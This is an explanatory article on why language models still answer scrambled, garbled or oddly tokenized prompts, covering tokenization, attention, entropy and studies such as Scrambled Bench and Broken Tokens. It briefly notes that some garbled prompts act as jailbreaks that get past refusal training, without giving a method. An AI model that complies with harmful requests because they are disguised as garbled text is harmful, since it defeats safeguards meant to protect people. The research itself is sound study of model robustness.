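# Garbled, noisy and chopped-up prompts that language models still answer coherently

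## How a model reads a prompt, and the ways a prompt can be broken

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. People mostly give these systems ordinary sentences, but researchers have also given them words with scrambled letters, questions with half the words missing, sentences in invented vocabulary and strings of symbols that no person could read. The models often answer fluently and sometimes correctly. A garbled prompt is any input whose normal written form is damaged, cut up or replaced by nonsense.

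This tolerance is useful because people mistype, but it also creates a risk. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some garbled prompts are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply anyway. Following a prompt through the model helps explain why it responds to such input at all.

### From text to tokens

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. More precisely, models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model receives it.

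A tokenizer with only whole words in its vocabulary would fail on garbled text because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it cannot handle a word that was absent from its training data. Splitting text into single characters solves that problem but produces very small units. Current models use units between these two sizes, mostly through byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted for language.

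In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) run the algorithm on a toy text, "set new new renew reset renew". It starts from single characters and finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, "n" and "e", which occurs four times, so "ne" becomes a token. Next "ne" and "w" merge into "new", and a few rounds later the vocabulary contains "re" as a piece that begins words. Real tokenizers use tens of thousands of merges; the one for OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. A word that wasn't in its training text, such as "lower", is split into "low" and "er", and a very unusual word is split into single letters. Most tokenizers work on the bytes that encode the characters, and since a byte has only 256 possible values, they can tokenize any input.

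The tokenizer never rejects text. It converts garbled text into tokens too, but they differ from the tokens for the clean text, and there are usually more of them. The model receives "Waht" as different tokens from "What", with different identification numbers, so any connection between the two has to come from training. Much smaller changes also alter the tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer treats "anyhow" as one token after a space, but "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence as two.

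Splitting words into pieces somewhat worsens performance even on correct English. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer cuts into four pieces, and reports that models generally did better on inputs in which every word stayed whole. But tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, so part of that gap may reflect harder questions.

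### Attention and the next token

The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the lists through many layers. The operation that lets tokens influence one another is attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, the design behind most language models today. For each token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the available tokens, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

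Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax is the function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(u)ᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model that generates text, a mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Each attention layer in the 2017 transformer ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

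Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1 whatever the tokens are, so the model can't give every token a weight of zero. If a prompt is entirely junk, the model still forms a weighted mixture of the junk and passes it to the next layer.

At the top of the stack, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, shows this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

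The program's choice of token depends on a setting called temperature. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 100 each of the four words has a probability of about 0.25. Temperature 0 means, by convention, that the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text each time. At any higher setting the choice is partly random. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) stresses that a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. Someone who may ask many times can therefore collect answers that a single attempt would probably miss.

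### Perplexity and output entropy

Two measurements recur throughout research on garbled prompts, and they are easy to mix up. Perplexity describes how improbable a given text is according to a model. One multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N tokens in turn, and then takes the inverse and the Nth root:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as though the model had faced two equally likely options at every step. If a typing error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 replaces one of the tokens and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 17. Gibberish has a high perplexity because the model gives nearly every token in it a low probability.

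Output entropy concerns the token that comes next. It measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.24 bits, which is close to certainty. In the "So long and thanks for" example the entropy is about 1.75 bits at a temperature of 1 and about 0.28 bits at 0.1. (Papers that use natural logarithms report smaller figures for the same distribution: 2 bits becomes 1.39.)

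Perplexity measures how unpredictable the prompt is to the model, and output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so one can be high while the other is low. A row of random letters that ends in "two plus two equals" has a high perplexity, yet a model may well give nearly all the probability to one next token. The single word "The" is a very ordinary prompt, but its output entropy is high because almost anything could follow it. Low entropy also doesn't mean the answer is correct, since a model can give a wrong answer a probability of 0.97.

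### What training adds

Everything so far describes the machinery. What the model does with it depends on training, which for present purposes has three parts.

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which the prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog" and the model continued in English with "The small dog crossed the road."

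Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model to predict suitable responses to tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions. The model seems to learn to follow instructions in general, including for tasks outside the training set.

Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, happens in more than one stage. Instruction datasets already include some examples of refusals. A further step, preference alignment, shows the model two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the one that people or another model preferred. The 2026 textbook also lists a stage in which models practise reasoning on problems with checkable answers.

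None of these stages guarantees how a model will handle garbled input. During pretraining, a model may have learned to understand a misspelled request without having learned to refuse it in that form, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model that refuses the correctly spelled request also refuses the misspelled one.

### Five kinds of garbled prompt

Garbled prompts differ in how they come about, and in whether anyone meant something by them.

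| Kind | What happens to the text | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged but recoverable text | Letters change places, vanish or give way to others, as in "Waht is the captial of Farnce?" | Present, and a person can usually work it out |
| Text with pieces missing or cut oddly | Whole words disappear, or words break at unusual points | Present, but some of it may be lost |
| Nonsense in a familiar grammatical form | The grammar survives and the sense does not, as in "The glorp frindled every mape" | None, though the form suggests one |
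| Optimised prompts | A search program selects tokens because they make a wanted output more probable | Usually invisible to people; the searcher has a goal |
| Purely random strings | Chance selects the characters or tokens | None |

The different kinds of broken prompt overlap. Enough scrambling makes a recoverable sentence almost a random string, and whether a person can recover a text is a poor guide to whether a model can.

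Random strings matter mainly as a control. A sensible reply to an optimised prompt shows little until we know how the same model responds to randomly chosen tokens. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) therefore compare their optimised prompts with both random token strings and natural language.

### Three meanings of "coherent"

Reports that a model "answered coherently" can mean different things. The output may be fluent, meaning grammatical, readable and sensible on its own. It may be relevant, meaning that it fits what the person behind the prompt intended. Or it may be identical to a target text that the experimenter fixed in advance. Readers can judge fluency from the output alone. To judge relevance, they also need to know the original meaning, so relevance does not clearly apply to a random string. To judge identity, they need the target text.

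*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of voice models that listen and talk at the same time, scores fluency and relevance separately. A grading model first rates each stretch of speech from 1 to 5 for whether it is fluent and makes sense. In a separate step, it scores whether the speech was an appropriate response to the partner's recent words, so a reply does not count as gibberish just for being off-topic.

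Identity is a much stricter test. Cherepanova and Zou count a success only if the output contains the target text, with the temperature at 0. In one of their failures, the target described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the pop group Glukoza. The model's output was fluent and on the right subject, but it attributed the album to a post-hardcore band, Glintshake, and added a release year and the names of two singles. In another failure, the target was a remark about a man's oppressive mortgage, and the model produced copy about cleaning services. Both failures get the same exact-match score, so Cherepanova and Zou also measure how probable the target was, given the prompt.

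Fluency is the easiest part of answering a garbled prompt. The model assigns probabilities to next tokens whatever the input, and training has pushed those probabilities toward sequences that resemble real text. Each new token also joins the context, so after a sentence or two the model is continuing its own clean text, and the garbled prompt matters less.

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, tested seven models on prompts that included empty strings, random characters and nonsense syllables. No prompt made all tokens about equally likely, so the models kept some preferences even when the input was meaningless. That finding deserves more trust than the reported strength of those preferences, because the average for transformers works out to roughly 12 bits of entropy per token for a vocabulary of 150,000, far more than one would expect of fluent writing.

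Models can write readable text even when the prompt contains almost nothing. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models, using 36 short openers without a topic, six of which were only punctuation. Most of the outputs were coherent and meaningful, but their subjects depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Meta's Llama models wrote literary text more often than anything else. The openers cannot explain that difference, because every model drew on the same set. Kwon and Zou collected these outputs without the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks a text as a user's message. With the template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted, which is better evidence than a page of fiction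 that the model has detected how little the prompt contains.

Even a response that opens with a sensible remark about the input may lapse into repetition, and a grader who saw only the opening lines would pass it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), an Nvidia model correctly described its prompt as a string of random-looking characters, then repeated a single symbol, absent from the prompt, until it hit the length limit. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B first suggested that the characters might come from another language or encoding, then produced more than 14,000 tokens that were almost all the same formatting marker.

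## Words with their letters scrambled

In September 2003 a paragraph spread across the internet claiming, in scrambled spelling, that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are", as long as the first and last letters stay in place. People now jokingly call the effect typoglycemia. The paragraph credited Cambridge University, which puzzled language researchers there. A page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge traces the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson reported that shuffling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding of a text, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page.

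People can read words with scrambled letters, but less easily than the paragraph claimed. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006), Rayner, White and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. About 40% of the words had swapped letters. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Swaps in the middle of words slowed them to 227, swaps at the end to 189, and swaps at the beginning to 163, which is 36% slower than normal. They still answered comprehension questions accurately, though half said they hadn't understood a few words.

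The famous paragraph is an easy case. Words of two or three letters can't change under its rule, so most small grammatical words stay intact and preserve the sentence's structure. Many of the swaps involve neighbouring letters, and the text is predictable. The same rule can turn "manslaughter" into "magltheuansr", which is much harder to read. Correspondents who sent the Cambridge unit Finnish and Hebrew versions said those versions were very difficult or impossible to read.

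Scrambling breaks up the pattern of tall and hanging letters that gives a word its outline, as Larson points out in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch*, so people's ability to read scrambled words is evidence against recognition by shape. The paragraph attributed this ability to reading each word as a whole, but Larson reports a consensus among reading psychologists that people recognise the letters of a word in parallel. Replacing letters does far more harm than moving them. In an older experiment that Rayner and colleagues cite, replacing letters made reading take two to four times as long.

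### Scrambled Bench

For a language model, scrambling a word changes its tokens. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues built a benchmark called Scrambled Bench to test whether models could still read such text.

They scrambled words in three ways. The mildest kept the first and last letters and shuffled the rest ("planet" might become "pnaelt"). The next kept only the first letter ("ptnela"), and the harshest shuffled every letter ("ntlpea"). They left numerals unchanged. With the harshest method, they also varied the share of scrambled words from 20% to 100%.

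In the first task, the model had to restore the original sentence. Cao and colleagues used 418 sentences from news stories published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They scored the result by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. "Teh" is two edits away from "the". The recovery rate is the share of that distance that the model removes:

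recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

If a scrambled sentence is 40 edits from the original and the model's version is 2 edits away, the recovery rate is (40 − 2) / 40, or 95%. The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would make every successful recovery negative, but the reported results follow the version above. When every word was fully scrambled, the sentences averaged about 135 edits from the originals, and GPT-4 reduced that to about 5.5.

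The second task tested understanding without asking for a repair. The model answered 346 multiple-choice questions about the news, using a scrambled passage as evidence. Some models answer many such questions without usable evidence, so Cao and colleagues measured a floor by replacing the letters of the passage with random ones. They then calculated how much of the gap between the floor and normal performance survived the scrambling:

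share kept = (accuracy scrambled − accuracy random) / (accuracy clean − accuracy random)

GPT-4's accuracy fell only about four percentage points, from 97.7% with clean passages to 93.4% with fully scrambled ones. With random letters, it scored 62.1%. It therefore kept 31.2 of the 35.6 points between the clean and random-letter scores, which is the 87.8% that the paper reports. A score of 62.1% is high for questions with four choices, presumably because the question, the choices and the surviving numerals help the model guess the answer.

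| Model | Recovery rate, first and last letters kept | Recovery rate, all letters scrambled | Question answering kept, first and last letters kept | Question answering kept, all letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8% | 77.9% | 90.9% | 65.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4% | 18.6% | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Falcon-180b | 82.7% | below 0 | 62.1% | 28.4% |
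| Llama-2-70b | 71.3% | below 0 | 75.0% | 34.3% |

All five models in the table handled the mild version fairly well, but their results differed more under full scrambling. A recovery rate below zero means that the model's answer was further from the original than the scrambled sentence was. The two open models at the bottom still got some information from fully scrambled passages when they only had to choose an answer, so a model that fails to restore a text may still understand part of it.

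GPT-4 also lost little accuracy on scrambled math problems. On multiple-choice word problems with five options, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2% when every word of the question was scrambled and the worked examples were left clean. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

Which letters stayed in place affected the models roughly as it affects people. Cao and colleagues scrambled the same words in four ways, each leaving two letters in place. Models generally did best when the first and last letters stayed, next best with the first and a random one, then with the last and a random one, and worst with two random letters. The students in Rayner's study likewise read slowest when the beginning of the word was scrambled.

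### Newer models

These results are for a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Studies of models from 2025 and 2026 mostly use other tasks and other kinds of damage to the text, so their numbers can't be compared with those in the table above, but they show that misplaced letters still cause problems for models.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that swapped letters and keyboard-style typing errors lowered accuracy, while inserted filler words did little harm. In a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), letter swaps lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but did not affect accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions. Extra reasoning didn't help OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which lost 14.7 points to keyboard errors with its thinking mode on, 1.6 times its loss with thinking off, although its accuracy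 on clean text was nearly the same in both modes. The model apparently did not reliably notice and repair the errors before working on the problem, and a misread word in a mathematics problem can make every later step wrong.

Restoring scrambled text exactly is also harder than getting its gist. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Korean idioms, each with only one correct order. Models often explained what an idiom meant but failed to put its characters back in order. A character in these scripts usually carries more meaning than an English letter, which may make the idioms easier to explain.

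Sometimes the user wants the scrambled spelling left alone. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, gave 15 systems images of documents and asked for the text. In one condition, about 7% of the English words had shuffled middle letters. Traditional text-recognition programs never changed a scrambled word back into the original. Many vision-language models, which process images as well as text, did so without mentioning it. Among GPT-5.4-mini's errors on scrambled words, 24% consisted of the correctly spelled original. For Gemini-3-Flash the figure was zero. (Lee and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but the categories cover only errors, and GPT-5.4-mini got only about 3% of the scrambled words wrong.)

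Scrambling some words on a page also raised the error rate on the intact words from 0.40% to 2.93% in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. Gemini-3-Flash's rate barely changed, going from 0.35% to 0.41%. The two models were about equally accurate on clean pages, so a test on clean text would not have revealed this difference.

Scrambling the letters within words disrupts a model less than scattering the pieces of words across a text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem from a written chain of reasoning. They scored 62% to 90% when the words of that reasoning were in random order, but with the tokens in random order, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.3% and GPT-OSS-120B 3.3%. Letter scrambling damages each word but leaves its pieces next to one another, where attention can combine them.

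### How a scrambled word regains its meaning

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, looked inside three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, to follow that combination layer by layer. They compared the model's internal representation of a scrambled word with its representation of the same word spelled correctly. Both are lists of numbers, so the angle between them measures how similar they are:

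score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the representation of the clean word and b is that of the scrambled word, both from the same layer. The top of the fraction is the dot product of a and b, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A scrambled word usually takes up several tokens, so Wei and colleagues used the last one, which is the only one that can attend to all the others in the word.

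Wei and colleagues took their test words from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension passages. Each target word had to have at least ten letters and be a single token when spelled correctly, and 7,556 of 20,000 samples met these requirements. They varied the scramble ratio, the share of inner letters out of order, across five levels from none to all. At the middle level, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also varied context integrity, the share of surrounding words that remained, across five levels, and replaced the missing words with underscores. This gave 25 combinations.

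At the lowest layer, the scrambled word had almost nothing in common with the original. The similarity score rose as the word passed through the network. By the final layer, it was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled and near 0.5 when all of them were, so the model had only partly recovered the word in the second case.

Wei and colleagues checked this score against the model's predictions. They compared pairs of differently scrambled versions of a word to see whether the version with the lower final score also changed the next-token probabilities more. It did in nearly every pair where one version was much more scrambled than the other. But heavy scrambling could lower the score and disturb the predictions separately, which weakens the check.

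On heavily scrambled words, the 70B model's score rose, levelled off and then declined in the late layers, while the two smaller models' scores kept rising. Wei and colleagues suggest that the large model stops reconstructing the original word and processes the scrambled one as something unrelated. But the score could also fall because a model's last layers shift from representing the current word to predicting the next one. It's hard to tell these explanations apart without a test of whether the 70B model could still name the word.

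Wei and colleagues also added up the attention from a word's last token to all of that word's tokens, including the last token. The more scrambled the word, the higher the total at every layer. A few attention heads accounted for much of it. In the 1B model, two heads in the lowest layer focused on the word's own tokens whenever it was scrambled, and three in the final layer did so for both scrambled and clean words. As the scrambling got worse, more heads focused on the word's own tokens, but the same ones stayed prominent.

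Part of that rise may occur because a clean target word is one token while its scrambled version is several, which gives attention more places to go within the word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* by adding a third kind of input, correctly spelled words split into as many tokens as the misspelled ones. They then looked for neurons and heads that responded to the misspelling and not just to the extra tokens. The next section covers the effects of such unusual token boundaries alone.

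In one experiment, language models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", with a stray letter or digit inserted into an important word of the definition. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typing errors reduced the smallest Gemma 2 model's accuracy on these misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. Switching off the neurons that responded to typing errors also reduced accuracy on clean definitions, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons also help the model process correctly spelled text.

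The results for the heads were weaker. In the largest Gemma 2 model, removing the heads that responded most to errors lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but removing random heads lowered it further, to 33%. Wei and colleagues observed where their form-sensitive heads directed attention but didn't remove them, so those heads may attend strongly to a scrambled word without being the part of the model that repairs it.

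Lee and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word per document and asked the model to read it. The model attended more to the word in several layers when it was scrambled, but its internal representation of the word, rather than the amount of attention, explained when it restored the original spelling. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of words whose final-layer representations stayed closest to those of the clean versions. The restored words were all short, and none had eight letters or more. This doesn't contradict Wei's partial recovery of longer words, since a model may recognize a word and still copy it as written.

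### Word form or context

*Word Form Matters* reports that context hardly helps models understand scrambled words. For a given amount of scrambling, scores were almost identical with full context and with most of it missing. They dropped slightly, and only when all context was removed. Wei and colleagues conclude that models rely on a word's form in a fixed way, whereas people rely more on context when the form is unclear.

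Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, started from the fact that some scrambled words can't be identified from their letters alone. If the order of the inner letters is ignored, "form" can't be distinguished from "from", or "three" from "there". If the order of all the letters is ignored, "who" is also the same as "how", and "silence" the same as "license". They counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, which has about 1.1 million distinct words. When the first and last letters were fixed, 1,372 words (0.12% of the vocabulary) collided with at least one other, compared with 13,904 (1.27%) when every letter could move.

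They take these low percentages as one reason why scrambled text remains readable. That is too optimistic for full scrambling, because the words that share their letters with another word include some of the most common in English. Multiplying the number of such words by their average frequency gives around 36 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. A reader who had only the letters would have to choose between possible words about once every three words, though many of the alternatives are rare ("with" has the same letters as "whit").

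Sperduti and Moreo used BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, to test whether context could identify the right word. They replaced the colliding word with a blank and compared BERT's scores for the candidates. BERT gave the right word the highest score in 96.58% of cases when the first and last letters were fixed and in 97.01% when all the letters were free to move.

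Always choosing the more common word would also score well on pairs like "with" and "whit", and Sperduti and Moreo don't report that baseline. But BERT was right 99.9% of the time for "cloud", even though the alternative, "could", is far more frequent, and that requires context. BERT did badly when both words fit the same kind of sentence. For example, it was right only 39% of the time for "spectre", where the alternative was "sceptre".

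The two papers seem to disagree about context, but they asked different things.

| | Wei and colleagues | Sperduti and Moreo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, which uses only earlier tokens | BERT, which uses the words on both sides |
| Target words | Ten letters or more, a single token when clean | Words that share their letters with another word |
| What the model receives | The scrambled word, with some or all of its context | A blank in an otherwise clean sentence |
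| What the researchers measure | Similarity to the clean word's representation | Preference for the right candidate over its rivals |

The words Wei chose can be identified with little help from context. Hardly any other English word has the letters of "relationship" between an "r" and a "p", so a model that can combine the pieces at all has only one plausible answer. Some short words do share their first, last and inner letters with another word, but they were too short for the experiment. Also, a Llama token can attend only to earlier tokens, so blanking out the words after the target could not have changed the score, regardless of how the model uses context when it goes on to write an answer.

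BERT never received a scrambled word, so its results show that the context contains enough information to separate the candidates, but not that a model reading scrambled text uses that information. In a real scrambled passage, the neighbouring words are scrambled too.

Cao found that GPT-4 restored sentences almost perfectly when every letter was free to move, even though this makes many common words indistinguishable by their letters alone. For example, "hwo" could be "how" or "who". GPT-4 must have used context, or at least which word was more common. Tsuji and colleagues also argue for context, because many of the neurons that respond to typing errors are in the middle layers, where models are thought to combine information from across the text. That evidence is indirect, and it concerns inserted characters rather than reordered ones.

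Most likely, models use the letters first and need context when the letters could spell more than one word. Testing this would require applying Wei's method to short words like "form" and "from", with the context that distinguishes them placed before the scrambled word.

### Where the ability comes from

Language models can read scrambled words, though nobody designed them to, and some of the attacks described later exploit this ability. Cao and colleagues suggest that it may come from training tasks in which a model restores damaged text, from scale, or from errors in the enormous amount of text that models learn from.

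The first of these has little support so far. The T5 and UL2 model families are trained partly by denoising, in which a model learns to reconstruct text with parts missing or corrupted. Their instruction-tuned versions answered more than 97% of the news questions correctly with clean passages. With fully scrambled passages they kept only 15% and 7% of the gap, and they couldn't restore the sentences at all. However, these models are much smaller than GPT-4, and filling in missing text differs from reordering letters, so a different denoising task might still help.

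Cao and colleagues also tested ByT5, a relative of T5 that reads bytes instead of subword tokens and so receives every letter separately. Its accuracy still fell from 73% with clean passages to 26% with scrambled ones, about what it scored with random letters. Receiving each letter is evidently not enough for reading scrambled words if a model hasn't learned that the letters' order can be wrong.

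Model size is a better-supported explanation, though the evidence comes only from comparisons between existing models. Within the Llama 2 family, the 7B model got nothing from fully scrambled passages, while the 13B model kept 12% of its question-answering performance and the 70B model kept 34%. Tsuji and colleagues also found that larger models were more robust to increasing numbers of typing errors. But Falcon-180b did no better on fully scrambled news passages than the largest Llama 2 model, which has less than half as many parameters. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, so we can't confidently attribute its lead to size.

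Only the effect of noisy text has been tested directly on a large model. Cao and colleagues further trained Llama-2-13b on three versions of simple-English Wikipedia articles. In the first, 60% of the samples had 30% of their longer words fully scrambled. The second imitated ordinary typing errors by swapping two neighbouring letters after a word's first letter. The third was a clean control.

Training on clean articles generally made little difference. Training on fully scrambled words improved the model on every task. Before this training, it made fully scrambled sentences worse, but afterward it partly restored them and did so better than Falcon-180b. Training on simulated typing errors also helped. When the first and last letters stayed in place, the model trained this way restored sentences about as well as the one trained on full scrambling, although its question answering improved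 little if at all. Training on ordinary typing errors can therefore help a model with kinds of scrambling that people don't produce by accident.

Sperduti and Moreo trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text in which they had alphabetized either all the letters of each longer word or only the inner ones. After 500,000 training steps, a model trained on clean text averaged 0.712 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 0.675 for the model trained on sorted inner letters and 0.694 for the one trained on fully sorted words. With four times as much training, the inner-letter model reached 0.709, while the fully sorted one stayed at 0.694. The clean-text model didn't get the extra training, and might well have stayed ahead if it had.

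Sorting also gives each word a single new spelling. The BERT models could learn "bacesue" as the ordinary way to write "because", much as one learns the vocabulary of a foreign language. Random scrambling produces a different spelling nearly every time, so the Llama experiment is a better guide to how models handle it. In that experiment, a modest amount of training on damaged words was enough to produce part of the ability in a 13-billion-parameter model. Whether GPT-4 acquired it in the same way depends on its training data, which OpenAI has not published.

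## Prompts with words removed or split in unusual places

A misspelled word has the wrong letters, and the tokenizer also splits it into unfamiliar pieces. Researchers can study the effect of the splitting alone by keeping the text the same and changing only how it is divided into tokens. A cruder method is to delete words or shuffle their order. Models cope with much of this, though some of the best-known results are less impressive than their headline numbers.

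### One word, three tokenizations

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same word into tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) uses "probable" as an example.

| Tokenization | What the model receives | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | probable | 1 |
| Two pieces | prob + able | 2 |
| Single characters | p + r + o + b + a + b + l + e | 8 |

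All three rows spell the same word. The tokenizer always produces the first row, which researchers call the canonical tokenization. The other two are non-canonical. The model's training data contained "prob" and "able" as parts of other words, but practically never as a way to write "probable".

An eight-letter word has seven places to cut, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible splits, though a split is valid only if the model's vocabulary contains every piece. A typical Tamil test sentence has about 10⁷² splits in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, according to Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*.

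Someone typing into a chat window can't choose among these splits because the tokenizer splits the text automatically. Experimenters bypass the tokenizer by giving the model token numbers directly.

### What models keep when the cuts change

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, trivia, mathematics and open-ended instructions. They gave the models three versions of each prompt, one in canonical tokens, one split at random and one in single characters. For the random version, they chose each piece with a probability proportional to the number of ways to split the rest of the word, which made every valid split finer than the canonical one equally likely. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

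| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen solved 87.3% of the GSM8K math problems with canonical tokens, 81.2% with random splits and 78.8% with single characters. The models generally did worse when a split produced more tokens.

These averages somewhat overstate how much performance the models kept, because they include correct guesses. On a set of easy science questions with four options, OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with single-character tokens. By the paper's measure, it kept 43% of its performance, but guessing alone would get 25% of the questions right. Subtracting chance from both scores lowers the figure to about 19%. One two-option benchmark counts as about 90% kept in Qwen's average, although Qwen scored below chance on it with normal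 tokens. Qwen's result still holds, since it also kept 94.6% on the benchmarks that required a written answer, where guessing rarely helps.

Zheng and colleagues built four tasks that depend on spelling or digits and tested Llama on them. Splitting the prompt into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, at inventing phrases for acronyms from 49.7% to 57.4%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

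Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3, and each group's place value depends on how many digits follow it. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, to get 8, 492, 079 and 913. This produced the largest gain, raising accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Splitting text into single characters doesn't help with every spelling task. It lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, an existing benchmark that tests how well models manipulate letters, words and sentences.

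### Where the tolerance comes from

Zheng and colleagues traced the tolerance to instruction tuning in three steps. They first compared versions of the same models from different stages of training, using open-ended instructions split into single characters. They scored readability by how many of the output's words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Models that had only been pretrained scored at most 0.317. When asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, one of them began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

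Next they instruction-tuned a small Llama model themselves, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The usual procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model stayed robust when it also learned to predict the instructions, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the chat template. Without a template or labels, the score dropped to 0.070. The score was only 0.181 when they used the template on ordinary text, putting the first part of a passage in the user's turn and the rest in the assistant's. The model therefore needed both real instructions with responses and a marked boundary between them to stay robust.

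The last step tested whether the pretrained model had failed to understand the words or had understood them but failed to answer properly. When asked to repeat a word given as single characters, the pretrained Llama model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%. Both did poorly at telling such a word from a real misspelling, scoring 48.2% and 55.8% respectively with two options to choose from.

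Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognise the word but treat it as a misspelling. The pretrained model continues the text in the same style, errors included, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in clean text however the user writes. This explanation fits all three steps, although they tested the changes to the training procedure on only a one-billion-parameter model and one dataset. On this account, the ability to recognise oddly cut words comes from pretraining, and the readable answers come from instruction tuning.

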